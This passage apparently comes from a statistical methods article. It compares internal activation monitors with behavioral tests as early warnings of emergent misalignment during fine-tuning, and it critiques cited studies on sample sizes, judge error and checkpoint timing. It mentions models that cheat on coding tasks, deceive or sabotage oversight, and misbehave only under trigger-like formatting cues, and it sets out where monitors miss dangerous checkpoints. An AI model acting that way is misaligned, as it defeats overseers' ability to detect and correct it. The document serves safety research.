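To read an internal signal, researchers usually run one forward pass per prompt, without generating a reply, and record a number, such as how far the activations lie along a fixed direction. If the readings have a standard deviation of σ across prompts, their average over n prompts has a standard error of σ/√n. Researchers can often measure the change since the start of training more precisely than this by using the same prompts each time. The same prompt and weights give practically the same number on every run, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

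To measure a behavioral rate, researchers sample replies from the model and have a judge, usually another language model, mark each one as harmful or not. If a share p of all replies is harmful, the standard error of the rate measured from n replies is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true rate of 1% and 100 replies, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself, and more than a third of such samples would contain no harmful replies.

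This difference is mainly between continuous readings and yes-or-no outcomes, and only partly between internals and behavior. A forward pass also gives the model's output probabilities, so a behavioral signal based on them has the same advantage over a count. If a study compares a probe only with a count of harmful replies, we can't tell whether the probe did better because it was internal or because it was continuous.

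The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built needs 115 forward passes per checkpoint. Their behavioral test needs 72 written replies of up to 600 tokens (word pieces) each, and a judge grades every reply twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. The test counts a model as dangerous at a 6% rate of misaligned replies, which means at least five if all 72 are gradable. A model with a true rate of 10% would then have a 14% chance of passing as safe, and one with a true rate of 3% would have a 6.5% chance of counting as dangerous. The monitor's lead times ranged from 10 steps (one checkpoint) late to 20 steps (two checkpoints) early, and sampling noise in the behavioral test could produce differences of that size.

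### What a count of zero rules out

If each reply independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful reply among n is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful replies at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a count of zero leaves reasonably possible. That rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) samples 400 replies for every condition it tests, 50 to each question. If none of the 400 were harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or one reply in 133. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a study would need about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful.

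The bound applies only to the prompts tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish recipe, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. They then sampled 100 answers to each of several questions. None of the answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Sample size can't explain this gap, since a rate of 8.7% would almost never produce zero cases in 100. Sampling more answers to the road-trip question would have made the researchers more confident in the result for that question, but it would not have revealed the misalignment on fishing trips.

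The gap was larger when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data. A behavioral score of zero can therefore mean that the behavior is absent, the sample was too small, or the prompts didn't elicit it.

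### The worked run with 20, 100 and 1,000 replies

In the worked run, the chance of a harmful reply rises from 0% at step 4,000 to 20% at step 8,000. The table shows the step at which a single checkpoint has a 95% chance of raising an alarm, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and that one harmful reply is enough to raise it. It also compares that step with an internal alarm at step 4,600, where the average reading reaches three standard deviations.

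| Replies at the checkpoint | Rate needed for a 95% chance | Step | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6,780 | +2,180 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4,600 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4,060 | −540 |

The internal signal leads, ties or trails depending only on how many replies the researchers sampled.

Even this comparison is slightly unfair to the behavioral signal. At step 4,600 the average internal reading is exactly at its threshold, so an actual reading has only an even chance of exceeding it, whereas the behavioral alarm has to have a 95% chance. The internal signal reaches 95% when x is 0.23, at about step 4,930. By that standard, the behavioral alarm comes 330 steps earlier with 100 replies, and 63 replies are enough for a tie. (In a full run, both alarms typically come sooner than these figures suggest, because every checkpoint gives them another chance.)

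### When the judge makes mistakes

Raising an alarm at the first reply flagged as harmful works only if the judge never flags a harmless one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on harmless medical, legal and security advice, producing 12 models that should behave well. They sampled 240 replies from each. The judge flagged no replies from nine of the models and one reply (0.42%) from each of the other three. A rule that reacts to a single flagged reply would have raised an alarm for a quarter of these models, whether the flagged replies were judging errors or real lapses.

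If the judge in the worked run wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies, this rule gives a false alarm at 18% of unchanged checkpoints with 20 replies, 63% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The alarm therefore has to require more flagged replies. The next table uses the smallest number that keeps false alarms at or below the internal rule's rate of about one in 740 unchanged checkpoints. The internal alarm is at step 4,930, so both signals have to meet the 95% standard.

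| Replies | Flagged replies required | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage | Internal advantage with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | never | not defined | +1,850 |
| 100 | 6 | 5,860 | +930 | −330 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 4,410 | −520 | −870 |

With 100 replies, the behavioral alarm comes 330 steps before the internal one, but if the judge is wrong about one harmless reply in 100, the internal alarm comes first by 930 steps. With 20 replies, the chance that a single checkpoint triggers the behavioral alarm never reaches 95%, because even the completed change triggers it only 82% of the time. With 1,000 replies, the behavioral alarm still comes first.

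Judges also miss harmful replies. If a judge misses half of them, researchers can observe only half the true rate and need about twice as many replies to see a first case. A stricter judge usually flags fewer harmless replies by mistake but misses more harmful ones.

Errors in grading individual replies matter more when a model is close to the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues had a second judge regrade the replies from the last checkpoint of 36 runs. The two judges agreed only moderately well on which replies were misaligned, with a kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet they agreed on whether each of the 36 models was dangerous or safe. A model far above or below the threshold can keep its label despite many grading errors, but the date of an onset depends on the checkpoints close to the threshold.

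### The toxic persona at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a "toxic persona" feature was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while a behavioral count was still at zero, which makes their result a good test of these ideas. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. The bad examples were insecure code in one series and subtly wrong health advice in the other.

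GPT-4o graded the replies to the 44 test prompts from 1 to 5 by how "evil" they were, and only grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. The definition required malicious intent or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so a model that only wished for more power when asked about its deepest wish would not count. The researchers replaced replies that were garbled, off-topic, absurd or refusals with new samples. They also read some of the high-scoring replies from every model they called misaligned. These steps make it rare for a model to be wrongly called misaligned, but they also mean the score takes longer to rise above zero.

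The paper doesn't state how many replies were sampled per prompt, but two details suggest 25. In another experiment, a footnote describes a remaining score of 0.1% as a single ambiguous case, which implies roughly 1,000 replies in total. An appendix gives misalignment rates of 8% and 28% for individual prompts, which would be two and seven replies out of 25. Twenty-five replies to each of 44 prompts make 1,100, and one in 1,100 is 0.09%, which rounds to the footnote's figure. If the models trained on mixed data had the same budget, a score of zero rules out rates above about 0.3% on these prompts. The choice of prompts and the strict cutoff would then be more likely explanations for the zero than a small sample.

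The paper itself contains some evidence for this. The researchers also tested the code models on a broader set of 179 prompts covering several kinds of bad behavior. As the share of insecure code increased, the score for code vulnerabilities was the first to rise above its baseline, before the scores for broader misalignment. This is unsurprising, since the training data taught the models to write insecure code. Because this score rose sooner, comparing the feature with it would have been a harder test for the feature.

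Wang and colleagues report something similar for models trained to cheat on programming tasks. The toxic persona was more active in a cheating version of GPT-4o than in a version trained without cheating, although both scored 0% on the 44 prompts. They see this as suggestive evidence of an early warning. But the cheating model also did worse on behavioral tests of deception, sabotaging oversight and inventing facts.

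Other studies have found behavioral changes at low shares of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues report that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when they had to format their answers as Python strings. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy and safety dropped sharply once 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. These studies used different data and tests, so they don't show that the models of Wang and colleagues were misbehaving at 5%. But they make it risky to conclude from a misalignment rate of zero on 44 prompts that behavior hadn't changed. Some specific behaviors may also be better early signals than a general misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that deception increased particularly consistently across eight models and 13 datasets.

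The internal signal, meanwhile, went through a long selection. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and obtained 2.1 million of them. They then narrowed these down:

1. They ranked the features by how much their activity on the 44 prompts rose in nine models that were already misaligned, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They artificially strengthened each of the 1,000 in the original GPT-4o and kept the 40 that caused the most misaligned behavior.
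3. They tried a range of strengths for each of the 40, limited incoherent replies to 10%, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
4. One of these ten, the toxic persona, had the strongest effect of all.

This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behavior. It also means that the researchers had fitted the internal signal to known cases of misalignment on the very prompts they used for the comparison, while the behavioral score had no such tuning. (How to correct for a search through 2.1 million candidates is a separate problem.)

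The comparison varies the share of bad data rather than training time, so it can't show how many training steps one signal appears before the other. The researchers did track the feature during training when they retrained a misaligned model on correct data, and it fell broadly in line with the misalignment score.

The models trained on 5% bad data also finished with a misalignment score of 0%. By that score they are negative runs, so an alarm based on the feature would count as a false alarm. It would count as a correct warning only if the models were misaligned in a way the score missed, or if the real target is the bad data. The second assumption is reasonable, and Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature to audit training data, but detecting bad data is different from giving early warning of bad behavior.

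### What to hold equal

Even when the internal and behavioral signals get the same budget, the comparison tends to favor one of them, depending on how the budget is counted.

| Held equal | Usually favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Internal | A prompt gives a continuous reading on one side and a yes or no on the other |
| Tokens or compute | Internal, more strongly | Replies are longer than prompts, and the judge has to read them |
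| Money per checkpoint | Internal | Judging adds a fee for every reply, while the cost of building the probe doesn't appear |
| Human or judge labels | Behavioral, if there are few runs | A probe fitted to graded replies needs many of them before its first use |
| Calibration data | Behavioral, if there is little of it | A test of replies works without earlier runs, but a fitted monitor doesn't |

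Matching token budgets can leave too few sampled replies to detect a rare behavior. If a prompt has 30 tokens and a reply has 300, the 115 forward passes in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor use 3,450 tokens. That is enough for about ten replies, even if the judge's tokens are not counted. Ten replies have a 95% chance of including a harmful one only if the checkpoint's true rate of harmful replies is at least 26%.

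Giving both methods the same number of labels can reverse the result. To calibrate the monitor for one model, Nghiem and colleagues graded 11,232 replies: 72 at each of 13 checkpoints in 12 training runs. A developer watching a single new run of 13 checkpoints could instead use those labels to grade 864 more replies per checkpoint, enough to rule out a harmful-reply rate above 0.35% if none of them was harmful. The monitor starts to save labels only after about 12 further runs of the same model, or later if it often sends the developer back to grade replies at a suspicious checkpoint. This comparison leaves out the compute for the calibration runs.

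The calibration runs also need to include enough dangerous examples. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted their monitor without any harmful-advice data and tested it on that category, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. It missed 68.0% when they also left out a dataset that encouraged reckless sports. For three of the four models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, because the remaining data contained at most three examples above the 6% threshold. They also report that a monitor calibrated on a well-behaved model failed when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned one, and that recalibrating didn't make it reliable.

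A behavioral test avoids most of this work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used only evaluations of checkpoints to find a safe stopping point, and the method worked in four model families without model-specific tools. The paper compares it with a technique that suppresses unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, which achieved a better trade-off but requires interpretability work on every model. Researchers could also use calibration runs to improve a behavioral test, for example by finding which questions bring out harmful replies first. If they use those runs only to fit the probe, the internal signal gains an advantage that isn't counted in the budget per checkpoint.

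The right sample budget depends on what researchers want to find out. To find out which signal began to change first, they need enough prompts and replies to make sampling error small for both the internal and the behavioral signal, however many that takes. To find out which monitor a developer should use, they need to give both monitors the same total resources, including those used for calibration, over the number of runs the developer expects to monitor.

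### The argument from low cost

A defender of internal signals could reply that low cost is their main advantage. Few developers will grade 1,000 replies at every checkpoint. In the worked run, a developer who can afford to grade only ten replies per checkpoint never reaches a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, even after the change is complete, while the internal signal reaches that level at step 4,930. A developer has a good reason to use a probe if it gives an earlier alarm for the same money.

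This is a sound argument that an internal signal can give a warning before a particular behavioral metric does at a particular compute budget. It doesn't show that the internals changed first, or that only internal signals could have given a warning. Measuring the average probability of a fixed set of harmful answers requires forward passes but no written replies or judge, so it could take nearly as little compute as a probe. A study that bases its argument on compute should include this measure as a comparison.

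A monitor can also be useful without giving an earlier warning, because it can reduce the number of replies that need grading. A developer could run the monitor from Nghiem and colleagues at every checkpoint and grade replies only at checkpoints where it raised an alarm.

### Too few prompts on the internal side

A small sample budget can hide a real advantage of the internal signal, just as it can hide a rare behavior. Suppose the noise of 0.05 in the worked run remains after averaging over 100 prompts and comes entirely from differences between prompts. With only 25 prompts, the noise doubles, and so does the threshold of three standard deviations. The last column compares the internal alarm with the behavioral alarm at step 5,860, which is based on 100 replies and a judge that makes mistakes.

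| Prompts | Noise | Internal alarm | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | never | not defined |
| 25 | 0.10 | 5,860 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4,930 | +930 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 4,460 | +1,400 |

Researchers who used 25 prompts would report that the internal signal warns no earlier than the behavioral one, but with 100 prompts they would find that it warns 930 steps earlier. With four prompts, no checkpoint reaches a 95% chance of raising an alarm.

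A probe's accuracy depends on the prompts used to define it as well as those used to take measurements with it. Nghiem and colleagues derived each of their seven directions from five instructions to show a trait and five to do the opposite. When they used random sets with three of each instead, the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed rose from 1.8% to 2.8% on average, and to 7.4% in the worst case. The share of safe checkpoints it wrongly flagged rose from 2.0% to 5.6%. Rewording all the instructions raised the share of missed dangerous checkpoints to 8.8% at the old threshold, and choosing a new threshold lowered it to 4.6%. The reworded version still ranked checkpoints almost as well as the original, so much of the loss came from using a threshold that no longer fitted.

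For a strong feature, even one prompt may be enough. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from aligned ones by how active their best features were on any single prompt from the evaluation. The features did worse on ordinary instructions unrelated to misalignment, so an internal signal also depends on the choice of prompts. If researchers read a probe only on unrelated prompts, it may seem to lag behind a behavioral test whose questions they chose to provoke the behavior.

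Adding more prompts at a single checkpoint reduces only the noise that comes from prompts. Weights also fluctuate from one training step to the next, and because these fluctuations affect the readings on many prompts at once, more prompts don't average them out.

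## Checkpoint spacing and the dating of changes

More prompts and replies make the readings at one checkpoint more precise, but they can't show what happened between checkpoints. If a probe's reading is below its threshold at step 4,000 and above it at step 5,000, the data show only that it crossed somewhere in those 1,000 steps.

When a change is known only to have happened between two checkpoints, statisticians call its timing interval-censored. Cancer researchers face the same problem whenever a scan shows that a tumor has grown since the last scan. Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026) explain in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* that most analyses use the date of the scan that found the change. This is usually reasonable if scans are frequent and regular, but it can bias the results if the gaps are long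 or differ between groups. In an early-warning study, the internal and behavioral signals take the place of the groups, and researchers often measure one much more frequently than the other.

### How precisely checkpoints date a lead

Suppose that the internal signal is first above its threshold at step a, with readings Δa steps apart, and that the event first shows at step e, with readings Δe steps apart. Each change happened after the previous reading, so

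> e − a − Δe < true lead < e − a + Δa

If both signals have readings every 100 steps, a tie means that the true lead is between −100 and +100 steps. A recorded lead of one checkpoint shows that the internal signal crossed its threshold first, because the behavioral signal had not crossed its own by the earlier checkpoint. But the true lead could be anything from just above zero to almost 200 steps.

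Some published leads are long enough for this not to matter. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and measured how well their activations separate by correct answer, using the distance between the groups divided by the spread within them. The alarm is the first step at which this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and the event is the first step at which test accuracy exceeds 95%. Golwala measured both every 100 steps and notes that all lead times are therefore multiples of 100. Across eight seeds, the recorded leads ran from 500 to 1,300 steps, with an average of 950. Even the shortest must be a true lead of more than 400 steps, so checkpoint spacing can't explain the result. (The choice of thresholds still might, since 95% accuracy is close to a completed change.)

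Averaging over many runs can reveal a lead shorter than the checkpoint spacing. If the true lead is 30 steps and both signals are measured at checkpoints 100 steps apart, a checkpoint will fall between the two changes in about 30% of runs. Those runs show a lead of 100 steps and the others show a tie, so the average lead is about 30 steps. This works only if the readings have little noise and the changes fall at random points between checkpoints.

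### Different schedules for the two signals

A change is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, so the wait until the next checkpoint averages half the spacing. These delays cancel on average if both signals have the same spacing. Otherwise, the signal measured more often gains an average apparent lead of half the difference between the two spacings.

Behavioral tests take more resources than internal readings, so researchers tend to run them less often. Suppose they read the internal signal every 100 steps in the worked run and test behavior every 1,000. On average, they then detect an internal change 50 steps late and a behavioral change 500 steps late, which makes the internal signal appear to lead by about 450 steps more than it does. The next table ignores noise and sets both thresholds at the same fraction of the final value, so both signals always cross their thresholds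 at the same step.

| Both thresholds | True crossing | Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage | Advantage with midpoint dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of final value | 4,440 | 4,500 | 5,000 | +500 | +50 |
| 26% | 5,040 | 5,100 | 6,000 | +900 | +450 |
| 49% | 5,960 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | −450 |
| 68% | 6,720 | 6,800 | 7,000 | +200 | −250 |

The internal signal's measured lead can be zero but never negative, because every behavioral test falls on a step that also has an internal reading. In ten such runs with crossings at random points, we would expect about nine internal leads and one tie. Nine leads in nine untied runs would be statistically significant (p = 0.004), even though the two signals always changed at the same time.

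Cancer trials show this bias in real data. Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival*, collected 97 trials in which the control group received no active drug. Each month of delay in the first scheduled scan was associated with a 2.2-month increase in the control group's median time to progression or death. Longer gaps between scans probably do not explain the whole increase, so trials of slower cancers may also have scheduled later scans. Within lung and other chest cancers, and within gastrointestinal cancers, the increase was about one month per month of delay. Regulators therefore want equal schedules. The European Medicines Agency's *Appendix 1 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2012) asks for the same methods and frequency of assessment in every arm of a trial,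 and the US FDA calls balanced timing "critical".

Researchers can equalize the schedules without taking more measurements by using only the internal readings from checkpoints where they also tested behavior. In the worked run, this makes every row of the table a tie. They could instead date each change to the midpoint of its gap, as in the last column. This removes the bias on average, but the date in a single run can still be wrong by up to 450 steps in either direction. The choice of date can also change a study's conclusion. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* includes a medical example that examined whether recent use of certain sedatives raised the risk of cognitive impairment in patients whose visits were about 92 days apart. The estimated increase in risk was 47% and statistically significant when impairment was dated to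 the midpoint between visits, but 21% and not significant when it was dated to the later visit.

Midpoint dates help establish which signal changed first, but they don't show when a developer would have learned of the change. A developer who tests behavior every 1,000 steps learns of a change 500 steps late on average, and a probe with more frequent readings shortens that delay. But this advantage comes from the probe's schedule, and more frequent behavioral tests would reduce it.

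The bias can also favor behavioral signals, because training software often logs the loss at every step, while researchers can measure internals only at saved checkpoints. In a public model suite such as Pythia, where most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this would delay detection of the internal signal by about 500 steps on average.

Testing behavior only after a probe raises an alarm is a sensible way to save money, but the resulting records can't be used to measure lead time. The recorded change in behavior can never come before the alarm. The European Medicines Agency warns about unscheduled assessments for a similar reason, since doctors who examine one group more often will find its relapses sooner.

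### Requiring several passes in a row

A persistence requirement has its own effect on dates. Suppose that a signal must stay above its threshold for k readings in a row, and that it crosses once and never falls back. If researchers date the change to the first of the k readings, the requirement adds nothing. If they date it to the last one, when the rule is finally satisfied, it adds k − 1 spacings. For two signals that cross at the same moment, the average apparent internal lead is then

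> (Δb − Δi)/2 + (kb − 1)Δb − (ki − 1)Δi

where Δb and Δi are the spacings of the behavioral and internal readings, and kb and ki are the numbers of passes required.

The next table shows the first case from the worked run, where both signals cross at step 4,440. The internal alarm goes off after one reading, at step 4,500, while the behavioral alarm requires three readings.

| Behavioral tests | Dated to | Behavioral date | Internal advantage |
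|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 steps | First pass | 4,500 | 0 |
| Every 100 steps | Third pass | 4,700 | +200 |
| Every 1,000 steps | First pass | 5,000 | +500 |
| Every 1,000 steps | Third pass | 7,000 | +2,500 |

Researchers can date an event to the first checkpoint that meets its criterion, because they identify the event afterwards. But they have to date an alarm to the last checkpoint needed to trigger it, because nobody could have acted on it sooner.

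*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires only the event to persist, and its definition could date the event to either the first or the third of the three passes. If it means the third, and if Xu evaluated accuracy as often as the defect (every 100 to 500 steps), the rule adds 200 to 1,000 steps to each lead. A persistence rule can delay a signal by far more than k − 1 spacings if the signal keeps falling back below its threshold, as in the Dyck run with a reported lead of 11,000 steps.

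*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* has the opposite asymmetry, since its alarm must persist for two windows but its event needs only one crossing. This can only shorten the reported leads, which makes the test slightly harder for the detector.

### A monitor and a behavioral test on the same schedule

Nghiem and colleagues avoided both problems by using the same checkpoint schedule and persistence rule for the internal and behavioral signals. They measured both at checkpoints ten steps apart, and a single reading above 6% was enough for either.

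Their seven directions, extracted from each model before fine-tuning, stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They predicted the misalignment rate from the drift with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets, and tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. With three seeds per model and dataset, there were 36 test runs of 13 checkpoints each, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

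In the latest version of the paper, the monitor misses four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raises five false flags. It does better than the monitors already discussed and four others that use different inputs.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of drift among the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
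| Size of the weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. Seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humor and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The random forest matters too, because a linear model with the same seven traits missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the safe checkpoints.

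The monitor also responds to more than the amount of fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In one model, the harmless data moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless data. Across all four models, the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. The missed checkpoints all had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, just above the threshold.

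The monitor identifies dangerous checkpoints well, but this does not show whether it can give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Training on the number sequences never made a model dangerous, so all 24 dangerous runs come from the other two datasets.

The alarm came before the event in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The leads ranged from −10 to +20 steps, with a mean of 0.4 and a median of zero. These figures imply that four alarms came one checkpoint late, three came one checkpoint early and one came two checkpoints early. The late alarms account for all four missed checkpoints, and the early ones for all five false flags. The monitor therefore disagreed with the behavioral test only within two checkpoints of the crossing.

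Accuracy scored by checkpoint also conflicts with early warning. A monitor that raised its alarm two checkpoints early in each of the 24 runs would give more useful warnings, but it would have 48 false flags, a rate of 19%. This monitor is fitted to predict the current misalignment rate, so we should expect its prediction to cross 6% when the measured rate does.

### What four early alarms and 16 ties can show

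Nghiem and colleagues write in their introduction that the monitor fires "at or before" the behavioral crossover in 20 of 24 runs. It also fires at or after the crossover in 20 of 24 runs, because the 16 ties count toward both totals. Ties become more common as checkpoints get further apart. If the researchers had checked each run only once, at the end, and the monitor had flagged every dangerous model, it would have fired "at or before" the crossover in all 24 runs. Later in the paper, they describe the monitor as mainly concurrent with the behavioral change, which is more accurate.

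The standard way to determine whether one signal tends to come first is a sign test, which means leaving out the ties and testing whether the remaining runs are consistent with flips of a fair coin. Here they split four to four, so the p-value is 1. If researchers wrongly counted the ties as early alarms, 20 out of 24 would give a p-value of 0.002, but counting them as late alarms would give the same p-value for the monitor being late.

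With only eight untied runs, the sign test has little power. The alarms would have to be all early or all late to reach the usual 5% level, since seven against one gives p = 0.07. Even if 80% of untied alarms were early, the chance that all eight would be early is only 17%. The test therefore doesn't show that early and late alarms are equally common. The 95% interval for the share of early alarms runs from 16% to 84%.

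The sign test ignores the ties, but they limit how far the monitor could have led. In each of those 16 runs, the two crossings were less than ten steps apart. The runs lasted about 120 steps, and most of the movement in the activations happened in the first 60, so the ties rule out a lead of more than about a sixth of that period. They can't rule out a lead of five steps, but a five-step lead in every run should have produced an early alarm in about half of the runs and a late alarm in none. Sampling noise in the 72 graded replies could disrupt this pattern, but the noise would have to be large to produce four late alarms.

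The average gives a tighter limit. If we treat the 24 runs as independent, the 95% interval for the mean lead is about −2.5 to +3.3 steps. The true interval is wider because groups of three runs share a model and a dataset. The lead also differed between the two datasets. On risky financial advice it averaged 3.3 steps, with ten for Llama and zero for two of the other models. The overall mean of 0.4 steps therefore implies that the monitor was 2.5 steps late on average on the misinformation data.

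The nine runs of Malhotra and colleagues had a different pattern. The internal peak came one checkpoint early in five runs, tied in four and was late in none. Leaving out the ties, a sign test gives p = 0.06, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The average lead was under three steps.

Closer checkpoints would help only where the change is slow enough to follow. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the activation drift reached its full size within ten steps. With readings every ten steps, no monitor based on that drift could have shown a measurable lead.

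### Adapters every five steps, behavior less often

*An Emergent Mirage* compares two signals measured on different schedules. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and reversed the order in other runs. They saved the LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights, every five steps. They tested behavior at "every 25th checkpoint", using 50 replies to each of eight questions. That could mean every 25 steps or, since checkpoints were saved every five steps, every 125. Each phase lasted about 700 steps, so it had either about 28 behavioral tests or five or six. By the half-spacing rule, the difference in schedules would make the adapter appear to change 10 steps before behavior in the first case and 60 steps before it in the second.

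The internal signal measures how sharply the adapter changes direction. For each step, the researchers compared its position five steps earlier with its position five steps later. A value of −1 means that it kept going straight, and +1 means that it turned back. An earlier study by Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) had linked a sharp turn of this kind to the onset of misalignment. (As a live alarm, the signal would be one checkpoint late, because it needs the position five steps ahead.)

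The researchers found a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match any change in the misalignment scores. If they tested behavior every 125 steps, the timing alone is weak evidence, since a change at any point between steps 125 and 250 would first appear at step 250. The later phases are more informative because the turn did not appear again, and the adapter's direction oscillated throughout training whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Such a signal can't serve as a dependable warning, however often researchers test behavior.

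When training switched to safe advice, the misalignment rate fell steeply within five steps, or 40 examples, which was too fast even for the adapter's checkpoint schedule. The turning signal needs a checkpoint on either side of a turn, so it could hardly have detected this one. Much of the drop was an artifact of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths.

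The two signals may also have come from different runs. According to the captions, the plot of the adapter's direction comes from models with a single small adapter, while the misalignment scores that the paper compares it with come from models with larger adapters throughout the network. This may be a labeling mistake. If it isn't, the comparison can't show that the turn and the misalignment happened at different times in any one run.

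### Averages across seeds

Runs that differ only in their random seed can go through the same abrupt change at very different times. If researchers average the curves before dating the change, the average rises gradually even though each run changed abruptly. In an invented example, the behavior jumps from 0% to 100% at step 3,000 in run A, 5,000 in run B and 7,000 in run C.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
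|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 6,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the internal signal jumps at exactly the same step as the behavior in each run. The true lead is zero in all three runs, whatever the thresholds, because an abrupt jump crosses every threshold at once. When the runs are averaged, however, the measured lead depends on the thresholds. If the internal alarm is set at 20% of the final value and the event at 90%, the average internal signal crosses its threshold at step 3,000 and the average behavior at step 7,000. The plot shows a lead of 4,000 steps that doesn't exist in any run.

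Averaging over runs can hide a real lead in the same way. Suppose the internal signal jumps 500 steps before the behavior in every run, and the threshold is 50% for the internal signal and 20% for the behavior. The average internal signal crosses its threshold at step 4,500 and the average behavior crosses its own at step 3,000, so the internal signal seems to lag the behavior by 1,500 steps.

Some researchers align the runs at the event before averaging them. This keeps the behavioral jump sharp but can still mislead about the internal signal. If the internal signal starts to rise at the event in two runs and 600 steps before it in the third, the average internal curve starts to rise 600 steps before the event. This looks like a general early warning, but it comes from a single run.

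The solution is to subtract the dates within each run before summarizing the differences. In Golwala's eight seeds, the alarms came between steps 3,500 and 4,800 and the events between steps 4,200 and 5,900, so the two ranges overlap. Pairing the latest alarm with the earliest event would give a lead of −600 steps, and pairing the earliest alarm with the latest event would give +2,400. Within runs, the lead was always between 500 and 1,300 steps. The average lead is 950 steps however the alarms and events are paired, but the standard deviation is 250 steps with the correct pairs and would be about 610 if the alarms and events were unrelated. The smaller standard deviation is evidence that the event tends to come late in runs where the alarm comes late.

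A developer needs to know when a change will happen in the current run. Howe notes that an earlier formula uses settings such as batch size and context length to predict when a model will form the attention component for copying. The formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why some seeds change earlier than others. Howe's forecasts use measurements from each run to predict that difference.

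## Searching many probes, layers and checkpoints

More frequent checkpoints let researchers date a change more precisely, but every extra reading is another chance for noise to cross the alarm threshold. Each extra probe adds another such chance at every checkpoint. Researchers who track many probes and report the earliest alarm will therefore tend to find an early one, even if no probe responds to the coming change.

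Suppose 1,000 independent probes in the worked run measure nothing but noise. Each reading has about a one in 740 chance of exceeding three standard deviations, so on average 1.35 probes will cross that threshold at the first checkpoint, at step 100. The chance of at least one false crossing there is 74%. If the event is the behavior reaching 10% at step 6,000, a false alarm at step 100 would have a lead time of 5,900 steps.

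Averaging over runs reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the probe with the longest average lead has usually also been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, gives a formula for the size of this effect. Leaving out any error that all candidates share, the best-measured candidate overstates its true value by an average of

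> (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. κ is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If 1,000 probes all have a true lead of zero and their measured leads have a standard deviation of 100 steps, the best one will seem to lead by about 320 steps.

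### Three searches that multiply

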